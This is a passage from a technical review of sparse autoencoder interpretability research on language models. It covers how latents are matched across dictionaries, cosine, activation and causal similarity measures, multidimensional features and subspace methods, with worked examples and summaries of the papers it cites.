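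The study averages this minimum cross-talk over all latents and divides it by the lowest value possible for any dictionary of the same size. Random dictionaries scored 1.0000 to 1.0005. All 40 trained matrices (24 SAE decoders and 16 matrices from the layers of a language model) scored higher, from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The training method alone doesn't explain the excess. SAEs trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of SmolLM2-135M scored 1.0038 to 1.0065, lower than those trained on the real model at all ten layers tested. This comparison covers one pair of models.

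A dictionary can be redundant even when its ratio is near 1. As the study points out, a dictionary made of repeated copies of an orthonormal basis has a ratio of exactly 1. Latents that never activate also affect the ratio, because DDᵀ still includes their directions.

*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) uses the log determinant of a matrix computed from the latents' activations. The diagonal entries encourage each latent to vary, and the off-diagonal entries discourage latents from carrying the same information. The paper argues that an ordinary SAE gets both effects indirectly through reconstruction, and that an explicit volume term therefore makes the decoder unnecessary. A determinant of activations can differ greatly from one of decoder directions, because latents with similar decoder directions may respond to different inputs.

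## Judging whether two latents are the same feature

Most researchers use the cosine between two latents' directions to decide whether they are the same feature. The volume spanned by two unit directions with cosine c is √(1 − c²), so it gives no information beyond the cosine. Often the latents come from different dictionaries, such as those from two training runs on the same activations. Latents have no natural order, so latent 7 of one SAE need not correspond to latent 7 of another, and a researcher has to find the counterparts before comparing them.

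### Finding a counterpart

The simplest rule is to pair each latent in dictionary A with the latent in dictionary B that has the highest decoder cosine with it, and accept the pair if the cosine exceeds a threshold, often 0.7. The alternative is a one-to-one matching that maximises the total cosine over all pairs. The Hungarian algorithm computes this matching efficiently.

These rules can disagree. Take four directions in a plane, with a₁ at 20° and a₂ at −30° in dictionary A, and b₁ at 0° and b₂ at 70° in dictionary B. Their cosines are:

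| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| a₂ | 0.87 | −0.17 |

Both a₁ and a₂ have b₁ as their nearest neighbour, and both pass the threshold. A one-to-one matching can use b₁ only once. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives a total of 0.77, while the other pairing gives 1.51. The matching uses the pairing with the larger total, so a₁ is matched with b₂ and fails the threshold at 0.64, even though it is closer to b₁ than a₂ is. The nearest-neighbour rule also depends on where the search starts, since only b₁ has a neighbour above 0.7 when starting from B.

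A cosine threshold of 0.7 is fairly loose. It allows an angle of almost 46°, at which about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. A latent can therefore count as the same feature as two latents that are orthogonal to each other, since each can be 45° from it. With a threshold of 0.9, two latents that both match a third must have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other.

### Retraining from a different seed

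In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents across the two SAEs, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both.

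Only 42% of the latents were shared. Matching by nearest neighbour gave almost the same figure. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30%. Wider dictionaries and more active latents per input lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

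The matched cosines had two peaks, which gives some support to using a threshold. They averaged 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner, and 0.33 for the others. An average of 0.33 is well above chance, since the nearest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.14. An uneven spread of directions would raise that baseline, but probably not to 0.33. Many of the unshared latents therefore seem to have a partial counterpart.

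A latent that doesn't reappear in another SAE can still be interpretable. One such latent responded to articles and similar words in legal text, and a description of it predicted well where it would fire. The latent paired with it in the other SAE, at an alignment of 0.27, responded mainly to punctuation. Paulo and Belrose chose such examples for their contrast, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

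In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them, and most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because this rule uses only decoder vectors and the model, layer and width all differ. Switching to one-to-one matching barely changed which latents matched, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.978 between the two sets.

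The latents that rarely reappeared also contributed less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable latents from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. As a group, the unstable latents also spanned similar subspaces from run to run, so a new run can preserve a latent's information without reproducing that latent.

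A latent can have a partner in another SAE without matching it closely. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, 66.6% of the latents had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder, but only 2.2% also had a cosine above 0.7 in both. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83.5% and 28.9%.

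Even the 66.6% may be partly due to the SAEs starting from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs from another type of SAE, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same weights. One of those two pairs had an average cosine below 0.2. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about comparisons between Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from the same seed.

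### Dictionaries of different widths

One-to-one matching suits dictionaries of equal size. If one has 768 latents and the other 1,536, at least half of the larger dictionary's latents will be unmatched. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask therefore used nearest neighbours, and they also tested what the cosine predicts. They trained SAEs of these two sizes on layer 8 of GPT-2, then added the larger SAE's latents to the smaller one, one at a time. A latent with new information should reduce the squared reconstruction error, whereas a duplicate should increase it, because the reconstruction then includes the same feature twice.

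| Highest cosine with any latent in the smaller SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Below the threshold, 96% of the latents reduced the error. Above it, the cosine was less reliable, since 32% of the latents improved the smaller SAE despite having a close neighbour in it.

Bussmann and Leask describe their choice of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary, but a short calculation gives nearly the same number. Suppose a latent of the larger SAE contributes hd to an activation, where d is a unit direction, and the smaller SAE has a single nearby latent with direction d′ at cosine c. The best approximation that this latent can give is chd′, which leaves a squared error of h²(1 − c²). Adding hd on top leaves an error of −chd′, whose squared length is h²c². The addition therefore helps if c² is less than 1 − c², or

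c < 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The calculation assumes that the nearby latent fires when it should and at the right strength. If it doesn't fire, or if an L1 penalty has shrunk its activation, adding a near-copy can still reduce the error, which may explain some of the 281 exceptions. If several latents in the smaller SAE overlap with d, R², the share of d that lies in their span, replaces c². For example, three orthogonal latents that each have a cosine of 0.45 with d give an R² of 0.61, so adding d would increase the error even though each cosine is well below 0.7.

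This may be why the best threshold differs between models. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs, both chosen by exploratory analysis. A threshold that works for one model can mislabel many latents in another.

Leask and colleagues call latents below the threshold novel latents and those above it reconstruction latents. They started with the smallest GPT-2 SAE, added the novel latents from the next larger one, and then swapped groups of similar latents. They moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288 with these two steps, both of which reduced the error on average. The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

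Some latents in the larger SAEs had high cosines with several latents in a smaller one. For example, a larger SAE might have one latent for blue squares where a smaller SAE has separate latents for blue things and for squares. Even if those two latents are orthogonal, the blue-square latent can have a high enough cosine with each to count as the same feature as both.

To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE used about four latents for each direction. It approximated the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, as a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. The sums explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Given descriptions of the components, a language model picked the right latent out of five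 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives a complete list of indivisible features.

### Decoder, activation and causal similarity

All these comparisons rely mainly on what latents write. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, set decoder similarity beside two other measures. For latents i and j, which may belong to different SAEs, the three are:

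- Decoder similarity is the cosine dᵢᵀdⱼ.
- Activation similarity is ρ = E[zᵢzⱼ] / √(E[zᵢ²] E[zⱼ²]), where E is the average over inputs.
- Causal similarity is E[eᵢᵀeⱼ] / √(E‖eᵢ‖² E‖eⱼ‖²), where eᵢ is the change in the model's output, such as its logits, when one removes zᵢdᵢ from the activation.

Activations are never negative, so ρ lies between 0 and 1. The formula does not subtract the means, as an ordinary correlation would, so even independent latents can have a positive ρ. For example, two independent latents that are each active at strength 1 on a random half of the inputs have ρ = 0.5. If each fires on only one input in a thousand, ρ is 0.001, so omitting the subtraction matters only for latents that are active very often.

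Leask and colleagues found that decoder and activation similarity largely agree. When they compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, the two measures had an R² of 0.87 for pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5. But the two latents in each pair came from different dictionaries, so two copies of a feature could both be active on the same input, which sparsity discourages within one dictionary.

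### When directions and activations disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs exactly with a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the other way round.

Two latents can have the same direction without ever being active together. Suppose every activation is x = tg, where g is a unit direction and t is either 1 or 3. Latent 1 is active only when t = 1, latent 2 is active only when t = 3, and both write in direction g. (In the original proof, t varies continuously and the two latents divide its range at 2.) A TopK SAE with k = 1 can behave this way. Suppose latent 1 has the score 0.5t + 0.5 and latent 2 has the score 2t − 3. At t = 1 the scores are 1 and −1, and at t = 3 they are 2 and 3. In both cases the correct latent has the higher score, and that score equals t.

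Two latents with orthogonal decoder directions can always be active together. For example, let x = t(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. If latent 1 has decoder direction g₁, latent 2 has decoder direction g₂, and both have activation t, then their decoder cosine is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

Both pairs are redundant. A single latent with direction g and activation t could replace the parallel pair, and one with direction (g₁ + g₂)/√2 and activation √2t could replace the orthogonal pair. The cosine similarity between decoder directions identifies only the parallel pair as redundant. An L1 penalty favours merging the orthogonal pair, because this reduces the penalty from 2t to √2t. Merging the parallel pair leaves the penalty unchanged, so an SAE can split a feature this way without increasing the penalty.

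Most real pairs lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose two latents have decoder cosine c, activation similarity ρ and equal average squared activations. If the best single latent replaces both, the share of their combined contribution that is lost, measured by average squared length, is

(1 − c)(1 − ρ) / (2(1 + cρ))

as long as c + ρ is positive. This follows from the eigenvalues of the pair's average outer product, which are proportional to (1 + c)(1 + ρ) and (1 − c)(1 − ρ). The single latent keeps the larger and loses the smaller.

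| Decoder cosine c | Activation similarity ρ | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 5% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 6% |

Swapping c and ρ doesn't change the formula, so the two similarities matter equally for reconstruction. Merging a pair at the usual threshold of 0.7 that never fires together would lose 15%, which is not negligible. The formula also leaves out what a reader can learn from the latents. Two latents with the same direction might detect it in different contexts, and merging them would hide which context it was.

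### Causal similarity as a product

Whether two latents have the same effect on the output depends on the later layers. Let J again be the Jacobian of the output with respect to the activation. If J is the same for every input, removing latent i changes the output by −zᵢJdᵢ, to first order. The average inner product of two such changes is E[zᵢzⱼ] times dᵢᵀJᵀJdⱼ. Dividing by their root-mean-square lengths gives the result of Suvorikova and colleagues:

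causal similarity = ρ × cos_M(dᵢ, dⱼ), with M = JᵀJ

For example, the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. Suppose that on three equally common inputs, latent 1 has activations 5, 0 and 0, and latent 2 has activations 3, 4 and 0. Their activation similarity is 15/(5 × 5) = 0.6. If the later layers double the second coordinate, then J = diag(1, 2), so Jd₁ = (1, 0) and Jd₂ = (0.8, 1.2), with a cosine of 0.8/1.44, or about 0.55. The causal similarity is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, much lower than the decoder cosine of 0.8.

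Because a cosine is at most 1, causal similarity cannot exceed activation similarity when J is constant. The two parallel latents above are never active together, so their causal similarity is 0, even though they have the same effect on the output per unit of activation. Causal similarity thus compares effects on the same inputs. The cosine under JᵀJ is the better measure of whether two latents would do the same thing if a researcher activated them.

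The cosine under JᵀJ can differ greatly from the Euclidean cosine. Two orthogonal directions can have identical effects if J maps them to the same vector, and nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects. For example, let u and v be orthogonal unit vectors and take the directions proportional to u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, whose Euclidean cosine is 0.98. If J maps u to zero but not v, only the parts 0.1v and −0.1v have any effect, and the cosine under JᵀJ is −1. This requires nearly all of both directions to have no effect on the later layers, so it is probably rare.

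The product rule fails when J changes from input to input. Suppose two latents have the same direction. Both are active on one input, and each is active alone on one other input, always at strength 1. Their activation similarity is 0.5. If the output is ten times as sensitive on the shared input as on the others, their causal similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. The clouds of logit changes that Hoang and colleagues measured suggest that J varies a good deal in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

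It also fails when removing a latent is too large a step for a linear approximation. For the one-dimensional function F(a) = a + Ka³, the slope at a = 0 is 1 and the curvature is 0, so the linear estimate of the effect of subtracting 1 is −1. The actual effect is −1 − K, where K can be any number. The function has to be nearly linear along the whole step, not just at its start.

### Matching by energy

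Suvorikova and colleagues let a latent have several partial counterparts, whereas under a threshold it either has a counterpart or doesn't. They weight each latent by its energy, the average of zᵢ², which is the mean squared length of what it adds to the reconstruction. They then scale the weights in each dictionary to sum to 1.

These weights act as mass that has to move from dictionary A to dictionary B. Moving a unit of mass from latent i to latent j carries a penalty of 2 − 2ρ, which is 0 if their activations are proportional and 2 if they are never active together. A transport plan is a table of how much mass goes from each latent in A to each latent in B. It must move all the mass in A and give each latent in B exactly its own weight. Suvorikova and colleagues choose the plan that minimizes the total penalty plus a small term that spreads the mass out and makes the solution unique.

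Suppose A has one latent for base64 text, and B splits it into two latents that are never active together, one with 75% of the energy and the other with 25%. If we ignore all other latents, the plan sends 75% of the original latent's mass to the first and 25% to the second. A one-to-one matching could keep only one of these links and would have to pair the other B latent with something else.

Their most detailed example uses SAEs with only 64 latents, trained on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model for children's stories. Latent 21 of one SAE and latent 13 of another both respond most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of latent 21's mass went to latent 13, but that was only 54.76% of latent 13's mass.

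The two percentages are not quite enough to conclude that latent 13 covers everything latent 21 does and more. Both describe the same mass, so latent 21 must have about 0.5476/0.9875, or 55%, as much energy as latent 13. It could not have filled more than 55% of latent 13 even if the two had always fired in exact proportion. The lower percentage therefore mostly reflects the difference in energy, which could arise because latent 13 fires on more inputs or just because it fires more strongly.

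The energy weights are more informative about whole dictionaries. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs from different seeds on GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a larger TinyStories model. The strongest latents, with about half of the total energy, accounted for 16–29% of the transport cost, while the weakest, with about a tenth, accounted for 28–40%. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that latents that contribute little differ most between runs. These experiments derive both the weights and the costs from activations, so they do not test whether matched latents affect the output in the same way.

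### High, low and negative cosines

A high cosine means that two latents add nearly the same vector, per unit of activation, to the reconstruction. They are good candidates for merging if both fire, but the cosine doesn't show whether they do. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports a few SAEs that each had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour in the same dictionary had a cosine above 0.97. In the one SAE that the researchers examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead: they never fired in a sample of more than 250 million tokens. Deleting them would not have changed any reconstruction on those tokens.

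If a latent has a low cosine with every latent in another dictionary, no single latent there writes its direction. Several latents together could still supply the same information, so one has to check the reconstruction. Bussmann and Leask did this for a latent that responds to "make sure" in an SAE with 1,536 latents, whose closest counterpart in a smaller SAE had a cosine of 0.35. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher, which suggests that the smaller SAE was missing something. A low cosine between a single pair of latents is even weaker evidence of a difference, because the two may always fire together or have the same effect on the output.

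Two latents with a strongly negative cosine can represent opposite ends of one variable, because activations cannot be negative and each end may need its own latent. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), the optimal SAE in a simple model uses one latent if the variable is usually zero and two opposite latents if it is usually nonzero. The opposite pairs disappear when the SAE's activations can be negative, which supports this explanation.

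*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports such pairs in trained SAEs. For each latent, the paper multiplies the encoder cosine by the decoder cosine with every other latent and takes the highest product as the score. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two near-copies would also score high, but the researchers did not observe any among the dense latents. When they removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, hardly any dense latents appeared, so the pairs reflect something in the language model and are not just an artifact of training.

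The two ends of such a line need not be opposites in meaning. A pair at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. A mildly negative cosine, such as −0.1 or −0.3, is not evidence that two latents share a line. In the toy models, independent features in a crowded space often had negative cosines because ReLU can remove negative interference.

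## Groups of latents that share a subspace

Two latents with a cosine of 1 or −1 lie on the same line. A larger group can share a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace, and comparing latents in pairs can miss this. Suppose a language model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points around a circle, and an SAE has one latent for each day. Neighbouring days are 51° apart, with a cosine of 0.62, and all other pairs have negative cosines. A search for duplicates at the usual threshold of 0.7 finds none, although all seven directions lie in one plane.

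Three latents at 120° to one another could reconstruct all seven days. Two could not, because activations cannot be negative, so two latents reach only the wedge between their directions. With three latents, most days would need two active latents, and for a day at distance 1 from the origin their activations would add up to as much as 2. With seven latents, one for each day, the same day needs only one latent, at activation 1. Seven is more than reconstruction requires, but training rewards the sparser code.

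A feature is multidimensional if its values fill a subspace of more than one dimension and do not break down into separate one-dimensional features. Feature splitting occurs when an SAE spreads one feature over several latents. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found rings for days and months in layer 8 of the language model Mistral-7B, and moving an activation around a ring changed the model's calendar predictions. They then selected 77 latents that respond to month names in a published SAE for that layer. The 12 latents that dominated the representation of months supplied only 28% of the activation within that set.

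### Covering a feature with single directions

Suppose the activations for one feature lie at distance t from the origin in a subspace of dimension q, and the SAE can spend at most k active latents on this feature. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that to reconstruct every such activation to within an error ε, the number of latents N must satisfy

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((q−k)/k)

whenever k is less than q. The constant C depends on q, k and how much of the sphere the feature covers.

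When k = 1, a direction approximates a point to within ε only if the sine of the angle between them is at most ε/t. These points form a cap around the direction and, if activations may be negative, another cap around its opposite. Together the caps cover at most a fraction (ε/t)^(q−1) of the sphere, so a feature that covers the whole sphere needs N to be at least (t/ε)^(q−1). This bound grows exponentially with the dimension. For an error of 10%, it gives at least 10 latents for a circle, 100 for a sphere in three dimensions and 100,000 for one in six. The exact number for a circle is 16, or 32 with nonnegative activations.

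The bound weakens quickly as k, the number of active latents, grows. In six dimensions the exponent is 5 with one active latent, 2 with two and 1 with three. With six active latents, a basis is enough, or a few more directions if activations cannot be negative. The bound does not apply to an SAE that can use two active latents for the days of the week. Allowing more error also weakens the bound. With one active latent in six dimensions, an error of 50% lowers it from 100,000 to 32.

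Dalili and Mahdavi also tested the effect of the budget of active latents on synthetic activations, each the sum of four features with 1 to 16 dimensions. They counted how many latents of a TopK SAE supplied 90% of the squared contributions to each feature. With 64 active latents per input, a 16-dimensional feature used about 32 latents. With 32 active, it used 647, and the variance explained within its subspace fell from 93% to 47%. Four-dimensional features used about 8 latents with either budget. Two latents per dimension is the expected number if each axis needs a pair of latents pointing in opposite directions.

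### What an L1 penalty rewards

The covering bound gives the number of latents a good reconstruction needs, but an L1 penalty can favor adding latents even when a basis is enough. For example, suppose the loss is ½‖x − x̂‖² plus λ times the sum of the absolute activations, with λ = 0.2 and x = (1, 1)/√2. If the decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best activations are 0.707 − 0.2 = 0.507 each, and the loss is 0.04 + 0.203 = 0.243. If the dictionary also includes the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, using that direction alone with activation 0.8 gives a loss of 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18. The third direction does not enlarge the span, but it allows x to be approximated with less total activation.

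The general proof uses the residual left by shrinkage. With an orthonormal basis, the best code falls short of x by λ in every coordinate it uses. Let c be the basis coordinates of a new unit direction whose signs match those of x. Its inner product with the residual is λ(|c₁| + … + |c_q|), which exceeds λ unless the new direction is itself a basis vector. Since λ is the penalty per unit of activation, using the new direction a little lowers the loss on x. Dalili and Mahdavi show that this happens with positive probability if x is uniform on the sphere and λ is below t/√q, so the average loss falls. Padding the basis with exact copies is unstable for the same reason, since a slight rotation of a copy lowers the loss.

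The result assumes the best possible code for every input, which a trained encoder only approximates. It also doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

### Making groups sparse instead of latents

Dalili and Mahdavi's replacement, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), applies sparsity to groups of latents instead of individual latents. Each group has r encoder rows Eₖ and r decoder columns Dₖ. For an input x, the SASA computes pₖ = Eₖx for every group, keeps the s groups with the longest pₖ, and sums Dₖpₖ over those groups. The r entries of an active group's pₖ can take any value, positive or negative, so a day needs only one active group wherever it lies on the circle. A penalty on the sum of the singular values of DₖEₖ discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. In a synthetic test, groups that had learned a one-dimensional feature used an average of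 4.2 dimensions with the penalty and 7.1 without it.

Their theorem covers a single noiseless feature distributed uniformly over the full sphere in its subspace. If r is at least q, one group is active at a time, and the penalty is small enough, then every global minimum of the expected loss uses the same group for almost all inputs, and that group's map spans exactly the feature's subspace. The theorem does not show whether training finds such a minimum, or whether the groups stay separate when several features are present.

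Rotating the numbers inside a group, and its decoder columns to match, changes neither which groups are selected nor the reconstruction. Only the group's subspace is therefore determined, and the cosines between its columns are not meaningful on their own.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three standard SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2: TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Every dictionary had 24,576 decoder columns, with about 120 active per token. SASA arranged its columns in 4,096 groups of six. One measure was absorption, in which a feature's main latents activate weakly or not at all on some inputs and other latents represent the feature instead.

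| Measure | Standard SAEs | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance preserved | 99.6–99.7% | 98.7% |
| Mean absorption, first letters of words | 22–38% | 11% |
| Mean absorption, ten concept families | 46–55% | 24% |
| Accuracy in naming the family member (best standard SAE) | 69% | 86% |
| Score of automatic descriptions | 86–88% | 83% |

SASA's first-letter advantage depends on the number of active columns. With 60 instead of 120, BatchTopK had slightly lower mean absorption than SASA (9.1% against 10.7%). The test on concept families favours SASA because it scores a group of six columns as one unit and compares it with single latents.

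The naming test has a less obvious bias against narrow latents. It gives each method at most six columns for telling days apart, such as Monday from Tuesday, but admits only units that are active on at least half of the family's examples. In a balanced sample, a latent for Monday alone would be excluded. The 69% therefore measures how well broad weekday latents separate the days, and the SAE may hold the same information in narrower latents.

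The interventions are more convincing. When Dalili and Mahdavi removed the part of a Mistral-7B activation that lay in the weekday group's subspace, the probability that the model would repeat a weekday name from earlier in the prompt fell from 90% to 45%. Removing a different group's subspace left the probability at 88% or higher. The results for months were similar.

They also argue that splitting requires more training data, since every latent needs examples. But their formulas do not always show that a subspace needs less. For a six-dimensional feature in 768 dimensions, with 10% error and 95% confidence, about 4.8 million examples are enough to guarantee finding the subspace, while a split dictionary needs at least 1.4 million for every latent to receive one example. The number for the subspace is smaller only when the feature has seven or more dimensions.

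### Principal angles

We can compare two groups using the principal angles between their subspaces, which don't depend on which directions within each subspace the latents use. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each further angle is the smallest among vectors orthogonal to those already chosen. If the columns of Q and R are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of QᵀR.

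For example, let one group contain (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another (1, 0.8, 0.6)/√2 and (1, −0.8, −0.6)/√2. The inner products between them are

| | First latent of group 2 | Second latent of group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First latent of group 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Second latent of group 1 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

The rows are orthogonal and have lengths 1 and 0.8, so these lengths are the singular values, and the principal angles are 0° and 37°. The two planes share the first axis and are tilted by 37° around it. Neither latent in the second group points along that axis, but a linear combination of the two does. The volume spanned by both groups together is the product of their separate volumes and the sines of the principal angles, so it is zero here because one angle is 0°.

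As with cosines, the baseline depends on dimension. The smallest principal angle between two random 40-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space is about 64°, even though individual random directions are nearly orthogonal. Among the 500 most active groups of a GPT-2 SASA, the median largest principal cosine was 0.13. Random six-dimensional subspaces would give about 0.15, so most groups overlap no more than expected by chance.

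Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared SAEs at neighbouring layers of GPT-2 using the subspaces spanned by the 50 leading principal directions of each decoder. The average principal cosine was 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and above 0.9 between later neighbouring layers. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces would average about 0.22, so the leading subspaces at layers 0 and 1 are almost unrelated.

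### From subspaces back to single latents

In Nelson and colleagues' proof that two well-conditioned SAEs must learn nearly the same latents, principal angles do most of the work. Take two supports that occur in the data, and remove from their subspaces everything in the span of the latents they share. If the restricted isometry condition holds at level δ, the cosine of the smallest principal angle between what remains is at most

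2δ/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.5, the remaining subspaces are at least 48° apart, so different supports cannot span nearly the same subspace.

The next step compares two SAEs. Choose k inputs that all have support S in the first SAE and support T in the second, where k is the number of active latents. Both SAEs reconstruct these inputs to within ε, so their subspaces have to agree closely. The sine of the largest principal angle between them is at most

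2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ))

where ζ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of codes, and is large only if the codes vary in every direction.

If two supports in the first SAE share only latent i, their subspaces meet only in the line along dᵢ, and the matching subspaces in the second SAE must meet near the same line. Nelson and colleagues show that the two matching supports share exactly one latent, the counterpart of latent i. After the paper was accepted, they checked the proof in the formal language Lean, found that their original assumption about varied codes was too weak, and strengthened it.

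Among the seven day latents, the Monday and Thursday directions have a cosine of −0.90. For a Monday input and a Thursday input, δ is therefore at least 0.90, and the guaranteed separation shrinks to about 19°. If a pair of inputs used three day latents between them, the directions would be linearly dependent and the condition would fail.

Trained SAEs are also far less accurate than the proof requires. With 40 active latents and inputs of unit length, the error on every input must be below about 0.007, even if the directions are orthogonal. The standard SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had an average squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to an error of about 0.4.

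They compared runs but did not report principal angles for trained SAEs. On synthetic data, an SAE with a stronger encoder reached a squared error of 0.001, and two runs then agreed almost perfectly on which latents were active (an overlap of 0.997). On Pythia-160M, the same design had the lowest error of the four they tested, at 0.148, but also the lowest agreement, at 0.375. Reducing the error a little does not seem to improve agreement when the error is still so far above the required level.

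### Clusters in trained dictionaries

Dalili and Mahdavi looked for shared subspaces in two published SAEs by clustering their decoder directions. For each cluster of more than three directions, they divided the number of directions by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the cluster's variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. The 80% cutoff explains part of these ratios. A cluster in which every pair has the same cosine has no lower-dimensional structure, but its ratio is still between 1.25 and 1.5. Some redundancy remains after accounting for the cutoff, more clearly in GPT-2.

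Li and colleagues instead grouped latents that tend to be active in the same passages. They found that latents in the same group also tended to have decoder directions in the same region, far more than they would if the geometry were random. Latents for mathematics and code formed one such region. Clusters this large are closer to topics than to single features, and latents in the same region can still span many dimensions.

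Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* deals with curved structures directly. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained an SAE on synthetic data containing spheres, doughnut shapes, Möbius strips and other surfaces, and varied how many directions it could use for each reconstruction. They found three outcomes:

- In shattering, every point on the surface has its own latent.
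- In compact capture, a few latents serve as coordinates for the whole surface.
- In dilution, a moderate number of latents each cover a region, and the regions partly overlap.

SAEs trained on real language models showed dilution. On a temperature curve, for example, one latent responded to cold weather at one end and another to extreme heat at the other. Goodfire also grouped latents by the statistical dependence between their firing patterns and found more curved structures in the spaces these groups span in Llama 3.1 8B. The published account is mostly pictures and gives no numbers for how often groups have such structure.

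### Atoms and molecules

Latents that share a component can also form a cluster without any curved surface. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" directions, only a few of which are active on any input. They prove that larger SAEs should recover more of the most common atoms, if the number of active latents is right. A small SAE, or one with too few active latents, may instead learn "molecules", combinations of atoms that often occur together.

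The SAEs had 512 to 131,072 latents and were trained on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The clearest example involves the first letters of words. With 512 latents, a single latent responded to nearly all the tested words beginning with "a". With 2,048, separate latents for "ab" and "ap" responded to many of those words instead. These two latents were approximately 0.85 × (ab) + 0.36 × (a) and 0.84 × (ap) + 0.34 × (a), where (a), (ab) and (ap) are directions from the largest SAE. With 131,072 latents, one latent again responded to nearly all "a" words, alongside separate ones for "ab" and "ap".

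If the atoms are orthogonal, the shared part gives the "ab" and "ap" molecules a cosine of 0.36 × 0.34, or about 0.12. Peng and colleagues found a similar median cosine, 0.144, among 22 latents selected for words beginning with "a" in an SAE with about 32,000 latents. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, the median was 0.008. Cosines between random directions in this 3,072-dimensional space have a standard deviation of 0.018, so the selected latents in the larger SAE are about as close to orthogonal as random directions are.

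The larger SAE also had 128 active latents per input instead of 64, so width may not be the cause. Peng and colleagues report that the temporary loss of the "a" latent did not occur when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. This fits the covering argument, in which a tight limit on active latents causes the splitting.

Their theory also shows how loosely data can determine an angle. Suppose a child feature j is active only when its parent i is, as "ab" is for "a". Then for any λ ≥ 0

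zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

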